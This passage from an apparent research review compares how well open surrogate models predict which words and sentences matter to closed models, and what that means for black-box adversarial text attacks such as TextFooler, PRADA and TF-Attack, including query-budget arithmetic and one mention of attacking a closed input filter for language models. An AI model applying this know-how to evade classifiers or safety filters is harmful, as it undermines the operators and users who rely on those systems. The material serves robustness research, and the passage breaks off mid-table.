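When two models both answer correctly, they agree more closely about the evidence than about how confident to be. Among prompts that both answered correctly, the median r² was 0.21 for predictions and 0.56 for deletions when the correct answer was "true", and 0.20 and 0.51 when it was "false". Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models which agree on the answer often disagree on why, but the contrast between the two kinds of agreement is weaker than their table suggests. Log-odds fall into two clusters, one for true statements and one for false ones, so two models that merely answer correctly will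 have a high r² for predictions across both clusters.

Agreement on predictions is still a good guide to choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with agreement on deletions. An attacker who sees the target's confidence on a sample of ordinary texts could therefore choose the open model whose log-odds match it best, without querying the target on shortened texts. If the target returns only labels, the attacker could compare only those, and the study did not test how well that works.

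### Single words

Models agree much less about single words, which are what attackers change, than about whole sentences. In a sample of 10,000 single words, the median r² fell to 0.17 over all pairs of models and 0.13 for open-closed pairs, a correlation of about 0.36. Noise isn't the cause, because the open models give identical results on every run and agreement between them fell just as sharply, from 0.40 to 0.17.

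The geometry of the models suggests where the agreement breaks down. Write z for a model's final internal representation of the prompt, Δz for the change in z after a deletion, and v for the direction in which "true" gains on "false". Then

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ × ‖v‖ × cos(Δz, v)

The first factor, the distance, measures how far the deletion moves the representation. The last, the angle, measures how much of that movement goes towards or away from the answer. For sentences, the open models had a median r² of 0.84 on the distance and 0.20 on the angle. For words, these fell to 0.54 and 0.02. Two models often agree that removing a word disturbs the representation, but they hardly agree on which way it pushes the answer. The angle explains only part of the disagreement, because on passage sentences the deletion scores agreed better (0.39) than the angles did (0.14).

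One likely reason for the disagreement is that most words in a BoolQ prompt have little to do with the question. The average prompt has about 146 words, including the instructions, and removing a typical one probably has only small effects that differ from model to model. A 20-word film review has a larger share of words that bear on the answer, such as "dreadful". Models may agree better on which words matter in a review, but the team did not test sentiment tasks.

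The word-level r² also mostly compares words from different texts, because ten thousand words spread over 3,270 prompts is only about three per prompt. An attacker needs to know how the words within one text rank. If both models scored every word of one text at about 2 and every word of another at about 0, the pooled r² would be close to 1 even if the models ranked the words within each text completely differently. Conversely, two models could rank the words in every text identically and still have a low r² because their scores have different scales from text to text. For sentences, the team checked for such distortions by subtracting each prompt's average score, and the median r² hardly changed (0.47 instead of 0.45). With about three words per prompt, the same check would provide little evidence of how the words in a text rank.

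### Size, family and task

The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, agreed poorly with every other model on predictions and was also an outlier on deletions. Its log-odds barely separated true statements from false ones. Above that size, a bigger surrogate isn't necessarily much better. Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly worse than Qwen 2.5 14B at finding the sentence that mattered most to a closed model (results below).

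A surrogate from the target's own family usually helps. The next table gives the median agreement on deletions between open and closed models. ANLI asks whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. WinoGrande asks which of two options fills a blank, and RACE consists of multiple-choice reading exams. Because ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, the team used a version of r² that handles several values at once, so the figures for these two datasets are not comparable in size with the others.

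| Task | Same family (3 pairs) | Different family (27 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| WinoGrande | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| RACE | 0.50 | 0.31 |

For single words, agreement was more than twice as high when the surrogate and target came from the same model family. But all three same-family pairs use Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate for a larger Llama, so the result depends on one surrogate. On WinoGrande, surrogates from a different family agreed more with the target.

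The figures for ANLI and RACE are also less reliable when a closed model is involved. The APIs returned only the 19 most probable tokens, so some answers had no score. On ANLI, 14% to 51% of answer scores were missing, depending on the model, and the team filled the gaps with a low value. On BoolQ they dropped such cases instead, which removed the deletions where the closed model was most confident.

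An attacker usually also doesn't know what instructions the target's operator has placed before the text. The team replaced the instructions for ANLI's third round with ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. Across pairs of models, the shifts had an average r² of only 0.09. This suggests that an attacker can't predict how instructions will affect the target by testing them on a surrogate, though the experiment did not measure whether new instructions also change the word rankings.

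### Recognising the texts on which models agree

Averages over a whole benchmark hide large differences between texts. For each prompt, Chlenski and colleagues calculated how strongly the surrogate's answer rested on a single passage sentence. They multiplied each sentence's deletion score by the sign of the log-odds, so that a positive number always means support for the surrogate's own answer, and took the largest:

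support = max over i of [Δℓ_i × sign(ℓ)]

This takes no queries to the target. They then checked how often the surrogate and the target had the same top sentence, meaning the one with the largest effect in either direction. For the three targets whose weights are not public, the table compares the third of prompts with the highest support to the other two thirds.

| Surrogate | Target | Same top sentence, highest support | Same top sentence, other prompts |
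|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o | 82% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4.1 | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 79% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81% | 43% |

On prompts where Qwen had high support, choosing a passage sentence at random would succeed about 29% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would succeed 55% to 63% of the time. Much of the surrogate's success could therefore be achieved without a model. Two hosted models typically chose the same sentence on 78% of the high-support prompts, so Qwen matched them about as well as they matched each other.

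The surrogate's confidence can't replace support as a predictor of whether the models agree. Qwen and the targets had the same top sentence on 57% of the prompts where Qwen was most confident and on 61% of the rest. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence, as with the review in which either of two words was sufficient.

Support predicted whether Qwen would match the targets mainly for "true" answers, which a passage usually states in one place. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deletion can't attribute an omission to any sentence. For "false" answers, Qwen matched the targets on 53% to 68% of high-support prompts and 44% to 52% of the others. Support was also a poor predictor when the two models gave different answers. When the target was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the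 time, even on high-support prompts.

An attacker could use this to divide up the query budget. If the surrogate's answer depends on one sentence, the attacker can rely on the surrogate's word ranking, but if the evidence is spread out, it may be better to rank the words by querying the target. The study did not test this in an attack, and reviews differ from BoolQ passages because they often repeat their verdict.

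### Why attention agrees so well and helps so little

The open models agree most on attention. When the attention each sentence received was averaged over layers and heads, the median r² between two open models was 0.90, and it was never below 0.75. Even Qwen 2.5 0.5B attended to much the same text as larger related models. But an open model's attention explained almost none of the variation in a closed model's deletion scores. The median r² was 0.001, and the highest for any pair was 0.024.

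Much of this failure occurs because attention has no sign, so the team also compared attention with the absolute value of the deletion score. Average attention then had a median r² of 0.20 over all segments and 0.14 on passage sentences, or 0.11 after they corrected for sentence length. So attention contains some information about importance, but not much.

Another internal signal, the distance ‖Δz‖ that a deletion moved the surrogate's representation, did far better and explained 0.43 of the size of another model's scores on passage sentences. Like attention, it has no sign, but it measures the effect of actually removing the text. An attacker who computes it must run the surrogate once per deletion, and those same runs also give the deletion score.

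The team calls this pattern an access-validity inversion. Signals that require access to a model's internals can agree closely across models and still reveal little about what drives the answer, so close agreement on attention isn't evidence that a ranking from a surrogate model will work.

### Influence on a whole text

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, report a result that at first seems more favourable to surrogates. They ran 67 open models on 850 documents and calculated the per-token marginal attention, which is the attention a token receives from all later positions, averaged over heads and weighted by how much each head passes on. After they removed the effect of position in the document, the average Spearman correlation between two models was 0.76. It was 0.01 when the two models were given different documents,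 so the agreement comes from the text itself.

They also compared gradients, which can be computed even for models without attention. For 16 models from six families, they measured how strongly the predictions at later positions depended on each token's embedding. The next table gives the average correlation between two models on the same document.

| Score given to each token | Correlation between two models |
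|---|---|
| Attention received, without weighting | 0.77 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.48 |

The lower figure for gradient times input makes sense because that score also depends on each model's embedding of the token. Most of the 16 models belong to two families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5, so the sample is less varied than the one for attention.

Maiorca and colleagues also prove a theorem about when two models must agree. Let J_t^(s) be the table of derivatives of the next-token logits at position t with respect to the embedding of the token at position s. The marginal influence of token s is its share of the total:

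j_s = Σ_t ‖J_t^(s)‖ / Σ_s′,t ‖J_t^(s′)‖

Suppose that two models' next-token logits differ by at most δ, both on the text itself and after a small shift in any one embedding. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- *Smoothness.* Shifting one embedding by a distance r changes a model's derivatives by at most M × r, for shifts smaller than some radius R.
- *Dependence on the latest token.* Every prediction depends on the last token read by at least a fixed amount, which a constant c sets.
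- *Decay.* The average combined influence of tokens at least k positions back is no more than ψ(k), which falls to zero as k grows, however long the text is.

The two models' influences j and j′ then satisfy

Σ_s |j_s − j′_s| ≤ (2/√c) × min over k of [kη + 2ψ(k)], where η = min over r of [2δ/r + Mr]

The quantity η limits how far apart the models' slopes can be. If two functions are never more than δ apart, the gap between them can change by at most 2δ over a step of length r, so their average slopes over the step differ by at most 2δ/r. The slopes may also change during the step, which adds at most Mr to the difference. The first term shrinks as r grows while the second increases, so their sum is smallest at r = √(2δ/M), which gives η = 2√(2Mδ) if that step is within the radius. The outer formula applies this limit to the k most recent tokens and uses the decay assumption for the earlier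 ones. The bound shrinks to zero as M and δ do.

The theorem makes agreement plausible but does not show how much to expect between real models. Maiorca and colleagues did not calculate the bound, and their measurements do not establish its constants. The left-hand side can never exceed 2, so a bound above 2 would not constrain it. The theorem also assumes that both models are functions of the same embeddings, but real models each have their own.

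The decay assumption seems the least likely to hold. Influence fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of one half to two thirds, and between a fifth and a third of it came from tokens more than 512 positions back. If the same law held for texts of any length, the total influence of distant tokens would keep growing with the text instead of staying below a fixed ψ(k). The proof needs the assumption only because of how it adds up the derivatives, and a version with squared norms doesn't need it.

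The experiments support the theorem's main idea. Among 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, pairs with closer next-token logits also had more similar influences, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between the logit gap and the agreement in influence. Likewise, on BoolQ, the models with the most similar predictions also had the most similar deletion scores. However, the theorem covers only influence. The link between influence and attention is a measured correlation, about 0.64 in the one model that the researchers examined in full.

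### Reconciling the two studies

Part of the difference comes from the units, because an r² of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.63 describe nearly the same strength of relationship. Rank correlations within a single text are a fairer comparison, and they are 0.41 for sentence deletions and 0.63 for gradient length.

The rest comes from measuring different things. Marginal influence adds up a token's effect on every later prediction, while a deletion score measures its effect on the balance between two possible answers in a single prediction. For example, a character's name in a film review affects many later predictions, such as pronouns and repetitions of the name. Two models could both give the name a high marginal influence even though changing it would not alter their classification of the review. Marginal influence also ignores the direction of a token's effect, which is where the models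 in the BoolQ experiment differed.

One step of the proof does apply to a single answer, because it limits the difference between the two models' derivatives at each position separately. If each answer is a single token, the gradients of the two models' log-odds for any one token therefore differ by at most √2 × η. If two tokens' gradient norms on the surrogate are more than 2√2 × η apart, the tokens must be in the same order on the target. The norms for a few decisive words might exceed the others by that much. The norms for the many words with little effect on the answer are probably closer together, which is consistent with the weak agreement on single words. The guarantee also covers only small shifts in an embedding, whereas an attacker has to delete or replace the whole word.

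### Small models that explain large ones

Other researchers have used small models to explain large ones because scoring every part of a long prompt takes a lot of computation. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) try to identify which sentences or paragraphs of a prompt a model with about 70 billion parameters relied on for its answer. They use a deletion score, which is the fall in the log-probability of the large model's answer when a sentence or paragraph is removed, but calculate it on a model with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the same family. The small model only has to estimate how probable the large model's answer is with and without that text. An attacker can do the same with the label the target model returns.

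On questions from HotpotQA, which come with several paragraphs to read, the small models' scores correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. When Liu and colleagues kept the half of the sources that a small model scored highest, they retained 90% of the important ones, whereas a random half would retain 50%. One of their methods uses the small model to shorten the list, then scores the remaining sources with the large one.

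An attacker could copy this by having the surrogate discard half the words and ranking the rest on the target. For a 215-word review, that would take about 109 queries instead of 216. This relies on the surrogate discarding words as reliably as it discards paragraphs, which the results on single words make doubtful. The small models also came from the same family as the large ones, and question answering is a favourable case because only a few sources usually matter.

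Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, extended the idea to closed targets and to models from different families. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, on sentiment, multiple-choice questions and short answers. They explained each prediction with LIME or a related method, Kernel SHAP, using 1,000 altered copies of the text. They then measured fidelity, which is how well an explanation built on the small model predicts the large model's output on altered copies. They report that the small models' explanations were over 90% as faithful as those built on the target itself, at about 11% of the cost.

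That figure applies only to cases that passed two checks. Before using a small model for a task, Liu and colleagues ran a statistical test of whether its explanations reached at least 90% of the target's own fidelity on average. For each text, they also required both models to make the same prediction. This selection largely explains why the remaining models have a fidelity above 90%. The result shows that suitable small models exist for these tasks, but not that an untested surrogate would do as well.

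The second check takes little extra work for an attacker, who needs the target's label for the original text anyway. The BoolQ results also support it, since agreement on the top sentence dropped when the two models gave different answers. The first check compares explanations on up to 50 texts, which could take 50,000 queries to the target at 1,000 altered copies per text. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text would have to attack 500 texts to use as many queries on the attacks as on the check.

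High fidelity doesn't guarantee a matching word ranking. Suppose fidelity is the share of a review's altered copies for which the explanation correctly predicts the target model's label, and the target labels 85% of the copies negative. An explanation that gives every word a score of zero and always predicts "negative" would have 85% fidelity. That is only five percentage points below an explanation that is right 90% of the time, even though it doesn't rank the words at all.

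Fidelity may also be higher because LIME removes many words at once and averages across a thousand copies. This smooths out some of the small, model-specific effects that appear when only one word is missing. If so, an attacker could get a ranking that transfers better by running LIME on the surrogate than by deleting single words. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

### The top few words

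As in the comparison of methods on a single model, an attacker needs the rankings to agree only on the top three or so words. By chance, a word in the target's top three would also be in the surrogate's top three 15% of the time in a 20-word review and 1.4% of the time in a 215-word one. A surrogate could do much better than chance even if the two models' rankings of the whole text had a low correlation.

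The figures for the top sentence are the closest available evidence, and they are encouraging for texts with one decisive sentence. Finding that sentence would also reduce the number of queries to the target. If it has 20 words, the attacker can rank them with 21 queries, instead of the 216 needed to rank every word in a 215-word review.

Correlations also don't show how many queries a ranking mistake wastes, which can be many near the top of the list and none near the bottom. With up to 50 replacements to try per word, two useless words at the top could use up a budget of 100 queries, even if the surrogate ranked all the others perfectly.

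These measures also don't test replacements. Two models may agree that a word matters even when no permitted synonym for it would change the answer. Settling whether a ranking helps the attacker requires running the attack and counting the queries made before the first successful replacement.

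## Does a surrogate ranking raise the attack success rate?

A surrogate ranking raises the ASR compared with attacking words in random order. Three teams measured gains of about 3.5 to 12 percentage points. A surrogate ranking usually gives about the same ASR as a ranking computed on the target, or a slightly lower one, and saves some queries. These figures are less certain than they look, because most of the experiments changed more than the word order.

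### Isolating the order

To measure what a surrogate ranking contributes, a researcher would run the same attack on the same texts with the words taken in random order, in the surrogate's order and in the target's order. The permitted synonyms, the similarity checks, the rule for keeping a replacement and the query budget would stay the same. A single random order may do unusually well or badly by chance, so the researcher would try several and average the results.

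A test of whether a surrogate ranking raises the attack success rate (ASR) needs a limit on the number of queries or changed words. Without one, attacking words in random order can reach nearly the same ASR as following a ranking. This happened in some of the tests by Yoo and colleagues, which compared random order with a deletion-based ranking.

The researcher must also decide whether ranking queries count towards the budget. Suppose the budget is 300 queries, the review has 215 words, and trying the synonyms of one word takes 40 queries. The attacker must change three particular words to flip the label. The target's ranking puts them in the top three places, while the surrogate's spreads them over the top seven. If ranking queries don't count, the attack reaches all three words within 120 queries using the target's order and within 280 using the surrogate's. If they do count, ranking the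 words by deletion on the target uses 216 queries and leaves enough to try only two words, so that attack fails. The attack with the surrogate ranking still succeeds, because the ranking uses no target queries. The success rate therefore reflects the quality of the order when ranking queries are excluded, and its practical value to an attacker when they are counted.

It would also help to compare the surrogate's ranking with an order that needs no model, such as replacing adjectives first. If the surrogate does no better, the attacker doesn't need it. None of the studies below tried such an order with the same replacements.

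### Fewer ranking queries, more replacement queries

Explain2Attack tests a version of TextFooler that replaces the target's word ranking with a surrogate's but keeps everything else, including the queries to the target during word replacement. Hossam and colleagues trained two networks together on reviews from a different dataset. The first, called the selector, picks a fixed number of words from a review, and the second predicts the review's label from those words alone. Training maximises an estimate of the mutual information between the chosen words and the label, which measures how informative the words are about the label, so the selector learns to find words that carry sentiment. The researchers then discard the second network and rank words by the raw scores the selector assigns before it picks any.

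One run of the selector ranks a whole text, and neither training nor ranking takes any queries to the target.

The attack success rate hardly changed. Against BERT on IMDB, it was 87.7% with the selector's ranking and 87.1% with TextFooler's, and on MR it was 85.2% and 84.9%. Across eight combinations of target and dataset, the target's accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.56 percentage points, and TextFooler was ahead in five. Against the convolutional and recurrent networks, both attacks succeeded on more than 95% of texts, which left almost no room for a better ranking to raise the rate.

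Total queries fell by less than the number of ranking queries avoided. In the table below, the estimates marked "about" are based on average text lengths, and the other figures come from Hossam and colleagues' results.

| Target and dataset | Ranking queries avoided | Total queries saved | Extra replacement queries | Words changed by TextFooler | Words changed by Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
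| BERT, IMDB | about 216 | 107 | about 109 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | about 216 | 40 | about 176 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | about 216 | 60 | about 156 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| BERT, MR | about 21 | −2 | about 23 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Convolutional network, MR | about 21 | 4 | about 17 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Recurrent network, MR | about 21 | 3 | about 18 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

On IMDB, the extra replacement queries offset between half and four-fifths of the queries the attack had saved on ranking. On the short MR reviews, they offset nearly all of the savings, and against BERT they slightly exceeded them. This is probably because the selector ranks words less accurately for the target than deletion does, so the attack tries and changes more words before the label flips. The attack changed 14% to 57% more words in all eight combinations.

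Hossam and colleagues also compare the attacks by queries per changed word, and treat a lower number as better. For BERT on IMDB, the figure was 39.7 for Explain2Attack and 52.5 for TextFooler. But an attack can improve this score by changing more words than it needs to. If Explain2Attack had used the same 873.5 queries to change 30 words instead of 22, it would have scored 29.1, although the altered reviews would have been further from the originals.

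The comparison may also slightly overstate the surrogate's performance. For each target, Hossam and colleagues report the result from the training dataset that worked best, which an attacker could not know in advance. They also did not run the attack in random order, so the nearly equal ASRs don't show that the selector's ranking was any good. Without a tight limit, a much worse order might have reached a similar ASR.

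### What a ranking adds to random order

Three other studies did include random order. Their surrogate rankings came from quite different sources: a small classifier's attention, a search ranker's gradients, and a large language model's output.

Maheshwary and colleagues took attention weights from a network trained on a different dataset from the target's, such as Yelp reviews when the target was an IMDB classifier. Their full method multiplies each word's attention weight by a second score, which they get by querying the target. To compute it, they swap in every permitted synonym of the word, turn each resulting text into a vector with a sentence encoder, and group similar vectors into buckets by locality-sensitive hashing. The hash has five bits, each recording which side of a randomly placed plane the vector falls on. Two vectors 10 degrees apart get the same hash with probability (1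 − 10/180)^5, or about 75%. The attack sends the target one text from each bucket, and the largest fall in the target's confidence is the word's second score.

The product resembles the one in PWWS, except that it uses attention instead of masking and tries only a sample of the replacements. The full method therefore still ranks words partly by querying the target, but Maheshwary and colleagues also tested the attention weights alone.

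Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, attacked search rankers, which score how well each document matches a search query and sort the documents by score. Their attack replaces words in a document with synonyms to move the document up the results. The target returns only the order of the results, not the scores. To train a surrogate, the researchers ran a set of searches on the target, labelled the top document of each 100 as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, and trained a BERT ranker on those labels. The attacker needs to run these searches only once for all the documents they later want to promote.

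The surrogate gives document d a relevance score f(q, d) for search query q. The attack tries to reduce

L(d) = Σ over d′ of max(0, 1 − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

where d′ runs over the other documents in the results. Each term is zero once the surrogate scores d at least 1 point above d′. Wu and colleagues rank the tokens of d by the squared length of the gradient of L with respect to each token's embedding, and attack the top 50 tokens in a long document or the top 20 in a short passage. The surrogate's gradients also select one synonym for each word. The attack then queries the target and keeps the synonym only if the document moves up.

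In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to sort the words of a text into five levels by their influence on its overall sentiment. This takes one call to ChatGPT per text and no ranking queries to the target, a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned as a classifier. The method tests whether another model's ranking can replace the target's, although ChatGPT is not an open model. One of their experiments uses the levels in BERT-Attack. That attack normally ranks words by masking each one and querying the target, and it uses BERT to propose replacements.

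| Study and data | Random order | Ranking from another model | Ranking from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues, IMDB | 90.5% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | 87.3% | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, MNLI | 88.8% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, documents | 86.1% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, passages | 87.1% | 91.4% | 94.4% |
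| Li and colleagues, apparently IMDB | 75.3% | 86.9% | 84.2% |

For Maheshwary and colleagues, the middle column shows results using attention alone and the last column shows PWWS, both against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, is a natural language inference dataset. For Wu and colleagues, the last column shows the attack with white-box access. Their success rate counts any rise in the results, even by one place, so it is not comparable to the ASR of an attack that must flip a label.

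#### Attention alone

Attention from a separate model added 3.5 to 3.7 points on all three datasets, about half of what PWWS added. With roughly 1,000 texts per dataset, the 95% interval for the IMDB gain is about 1 to 6 points. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking from an open model helps against a classifier. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Chlenski and colleagues that an open model's attention explained almost none of a closed model's deletion scores, because these attention weights came from small networks trained on the same kind of task as the target. The attack also doesn't need the ranking to show which way a word pushes the label, since the target's confidence shows that during replacement.

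Much of the information that attention provides is also available from the target. Adding attention to the hashed queries raised the attack success rate by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, though it also cut total queries by 19% to 34%.

An attack ordered by attention needs no ranking queries, and on IMDB it changed fewer words than random order did (9.3% instead of 13.3%). Yet it took 851 queries on average, compared with 508 for random order, and the pattern was the same on the other two datasets. Maheshwary and colleagues do not explain this. The words that receive most attention may have more synonyms to try than randomly chosen words. Or the version without hashing may still have tested synonyms on the target while ranking, in which case it isn't a pure surrogate ranking. Until someone explains the difference, the higher ASR doesn't show that attention would help an attacker with a small query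 budget. On these averages, random order might do better with a budget of 600 queries.

Maheshwary and colleagues tested their full method with a limit of 1,000 queries per text, and it succeeded on at least 200 more of 500 IMDB reviews than the best rival attack. PWWS used an average of 1,584 queries against BERT on IMDB, so it often could not have finished within the limit. The test did not include random order, which would probably have beaten PWWS too, since it averaged 508 queries with an ASR of 90.5%. The test shows that using fewer queries on ranking helps when queries are limited, but attention may have contributed little to that reduction.

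#### Long documents and short passages

The ranking added 10.6 points on documents and 4.3 on passages in the search experiments. Text length probably explains part of the difference, because an attacker who picks a fixed number of words at random is more likely to miss the important ones in a longer text. The documents have 1,129 words on average, so 50 random picks have about a 4% chance of including any given important word. The passages have 58 words, and 20 random picks include a given word about a third of the time.

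Wu and colleagues also tested the attack without using the surrogate to choose synonyms. When they perturbed the embeddings at random instead of following the surrogate's gradients, the success rate fell by only 2.0 points on documents and 1.2 on passages. In this attack, the surrogate helps mostly by choosing which words to change. This supports the idea that two models can be vulnerable to changes in the same words even when the best replacements differ.

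The target's own answers mattered far more than either. Another version of the attack replaced all the selected words at once with the words nearest to their perturbed embeddings, without checking each change on the target. It succeeded on 39.6% of documents and 47.8% of passages. This version also dropped the restriction to synonyms, so the missing checks alone don't explain the drop. Still, a surrogate ranking seems to work best as a list of suggestions that the attacker tests one by one.

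#### Can another model's ranking beat the target's?

The ChatGPT levels gave an ASR 2.7 points higher than the target's own scores did. Li and colleagues suggest why the target's scores might be poor. In a sentence they examined, masking gave a few words much higher scores than the rest on BERT, while on LLaMA the scores were nearly equal. If the target's scores barely differ, their order depends on tiny changes in confidence, and a judgement about the meaning of the sentence could well be more useful.

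The experiment doesn't establish that a surrogate ranking raises the success rate, because the attack differs from the standard one in how it replaces words as well as in their order. It replaces all the words in one level together and searches more synonyms at the higher levels. With about 1,000 texts, the 95% interval for a difference of 2.7 points also runs from just below 0 to about 6, if the two runs are independent. The 11.6-point gain over random order is too large to be chance, but some of it may also come from the different search.

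The result recurs on other data. Without worked examples in the prompt, TF-Attack beat BERT-Attack by 0.5 to 3.5 points on all six datasets Li and colleagues tried. They report the time taken instead of the number of queries. With the levels, BERT-Attack took less than a third of the time it took without them, but part of the speedup comes from replacing words in groups, so it doesn't measure the quality of the ranking.

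Of the three studies, *PRADA* comes closest to isolating the effect of the order in which words are attacked. Its random and surrogate versions use the same replacement method, attack the same number of words and change the same share of the text. The comparison with the target's ranking isolates the order less well, because white-box access also improves the choice of synonyms. None of the studies compares the random, surrogate and target orders under the same query budget.

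### When the surrogate resembles the target less

White-box access raised the search attack's success rate by only 0.1 points on documents and 3.0 on passages compared with using a surrogate. But the surrogate was an unusually good match for the target. It started from the same version of BERT, was trained on the target's results, and was almost as good a search ranker. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result and counts only the top ten, was 0.347 on documents and 0.331 on passages, compared with 0.381 and 0.344 for the target.

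Wu and colleagues then kept BERT as the surrogate and attacked two rankers with different architectures, Conv-KNRM and Duet. The attacks succeeded on 96.1% and 95.7% of documents, only slightly below the 96.7% against BERT. This suggests that the surrogate doesn't need the target's architecture, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat the random-order test on these targets. Against BERT, random order succeeded on 86.1% of documents. If it did even better against Conv-KNRM, the surrogate's ranking could have been much less useful there, and we couldn't tell from the final success rate. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the attack's success to the queries made during replacement.

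Later attacks on search rankers rely more on this kind of surrogate. They use its relevance scores to train a program that learns by trial and error which parts of a document to change, so errors in the surrogate affect more of the attack than just the word ranking. A surrogate trained on the target's results can also go out of date when the operator retrains the target, and the attacker then needs new queries to update it.

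There is less evidence on how much the training data matters. Explain2Attack and the attention method both worked with surrogates trained on another site's reviews, so the attacker doesn't need the target's own data. But those datasets were close substitutes, since restaurant and film reviews use many of the same words to praise and complain. A surrogate trained on news topics would probably rank the words of a film review badly. Hossam and colleagues don't give results for the datasets that worked less well, though they mention that the attack rate changed when they used a different architecture for the surrogate. Maheshwary and colleagues leave the effect of different training data to future work.

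In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters could not follow an instruction to sort words into levels of importance. The base version of LLaMA 2 returned usable levels with one of five prompts and the chat version with two, and the attack success rate in those cases was 11% to 14%. With the same prompts, the rate was 80% to 89% using ChatGPT's levels and 71% to 85% using Claude's.

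This is weak evidence about surrogate rankings in general, because an attacker can take deletion scores or gradients from a model that cannot follow the instruction at all. Open models have also become much better at following instructions since then. The effect of the request's wording may be a more lasting finding. Five versions of the same request to ChatGPT gave ASRs up to 9 points apart, nearly as much as the gain over random order, although some of that spread is chance because the test used only 100 texts.

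In all the comparisons so far, the researchers ran the target themselves and only treated it as closed. A 2025 study instead tested a closed input filter for language models. It found that a ranking from an open filter raised the attack success rate in 13 of 16 comparisons, by at most about ten percentage points, but it covered only one closed target.

### How a small gain can look large

Gains in ASR are easy to misread because they can be expressed in several ways. The attention ranking raised the ASR on IMDB from 90.5% to 94.0%, a gain of 3.5 percentage points, or 3.9% in relative terms. The share of reviews that survived the attack therefore fell from 9.5% to 6.0%, a relative drop of 37%. All three figures are correct, but someone who read only the 37% figure would expect a much bigger effect.

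It can be hard to tell whether a paper reports a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. Maheshwary and colleagues describe their 200 extra successes under the 1,000-query budget as 44.4% more, which is probably a share of the roughly 450 texts that the target classified correctly before the attack. It can't be a relative gain, because the rival attack would then have succeeded on 450 texts and theirs on 650, and the test had only 500.

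When the ASR is low, a relative gain makes a small improvement look large. In a hypothetical test on 80 texts, suppose random order succeeds on 10 and a surrogate ranking on 13. The number of successes rises by 30%, but the ASR rises from 12.5% to 16.25%, a gain of 3.75 percentage points that comes from only three more texts.

To see how much of this could be chance, treat the two results as independent samples with success rates p₁ and p₂ on n texts each. The 95% interval for the difference is approximately

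(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With these figures, the square root is 0.055, so the interval runs from about −7 to +15 points. The test is consistent with the ranking either more than doubling the ASR or halving it.

A researcher can learn more from the same 80 texts by checking which ones each order succeeded on. If the surrogate ranking succeeded on the same 10 as random order and on 3 more, the evidence for the surrogate would be weak, because three differences would all favour the same order a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. If the surrogate instead succeeded on 11 texts where random order failed, and failed on 8 where random order succeeded, the totals would again be 10 and 13, but the evidence would be weaker still.

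A researcher would need more texts, about 1,370 for each order, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain from 12.5% to 16.25% at the usual 5% significance level. This estimate again treats the samples as independent. Attacking the same texts in both orders reduces that number if the two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

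## How well do texts built on open models work against closed ones?

In text transfer, the attacker sends the target only the finished text, so the open model has to supply both the replacements and the order in which to try them. Such texts work fairly often against closed models from 2022 and 2023, particularly when the attacker sends several versions of each text. There is much less evidence on newer closed models, and it is less favourable to the attacker.

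### Crossing the target's boundary

Write Δℓ_T(w → w′) for the fall in the target's log-odds when w′ replaces w. If the effects of several replacements simply add up, a finished text fools the target only if

Σ_i Δℓ_T(w_i → w′_i) > ℓ_T(X)

where ℓ_T(X) is the log-odds that the target gave the correct label at the start. A shared ranking doesn't guarantee this. The left-hand side depends on the particular replacements, and the right-hand side on how confident the target was.

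Suppose both models rank "dreadful" as the most important word in a negative review, and the surrogate's log-odds for "negative" start at 2. Replacing "dreadful" with "formidable" lowers them by 2.2, so the surrogate's answer changes to "positive" and the attack stops. The text fails against the target if the target treats "formidable" as at least as negative as "dreadful". It can also fail if the replacement lowers the target's log-odds by the same 2.2. If those start at 4, they fall to 1.8 and the answer stays "negative".

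An attacker who builds a text on an open surrogate model can't change more words after seeing the closed model's answer, so they have to decide in advance how much to alter. TextFooler is badly suited to this because it stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, which often leaves the text only just past the surrogate's decision boundary. Attackers can keep altering the text beyond that point, or build it against several surrogates at once so that it depends less on the quirks of any one.

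### Early tests on small classifiers

Jin and colleagues took the altered texts with which TextFooler had fooled one classifier and gave them to two others. The table compares each target's accuracy on those texts with its accuracy on the original test texts and after a direct attack.

| Target and dataset | Original texts | Texts built on another model | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
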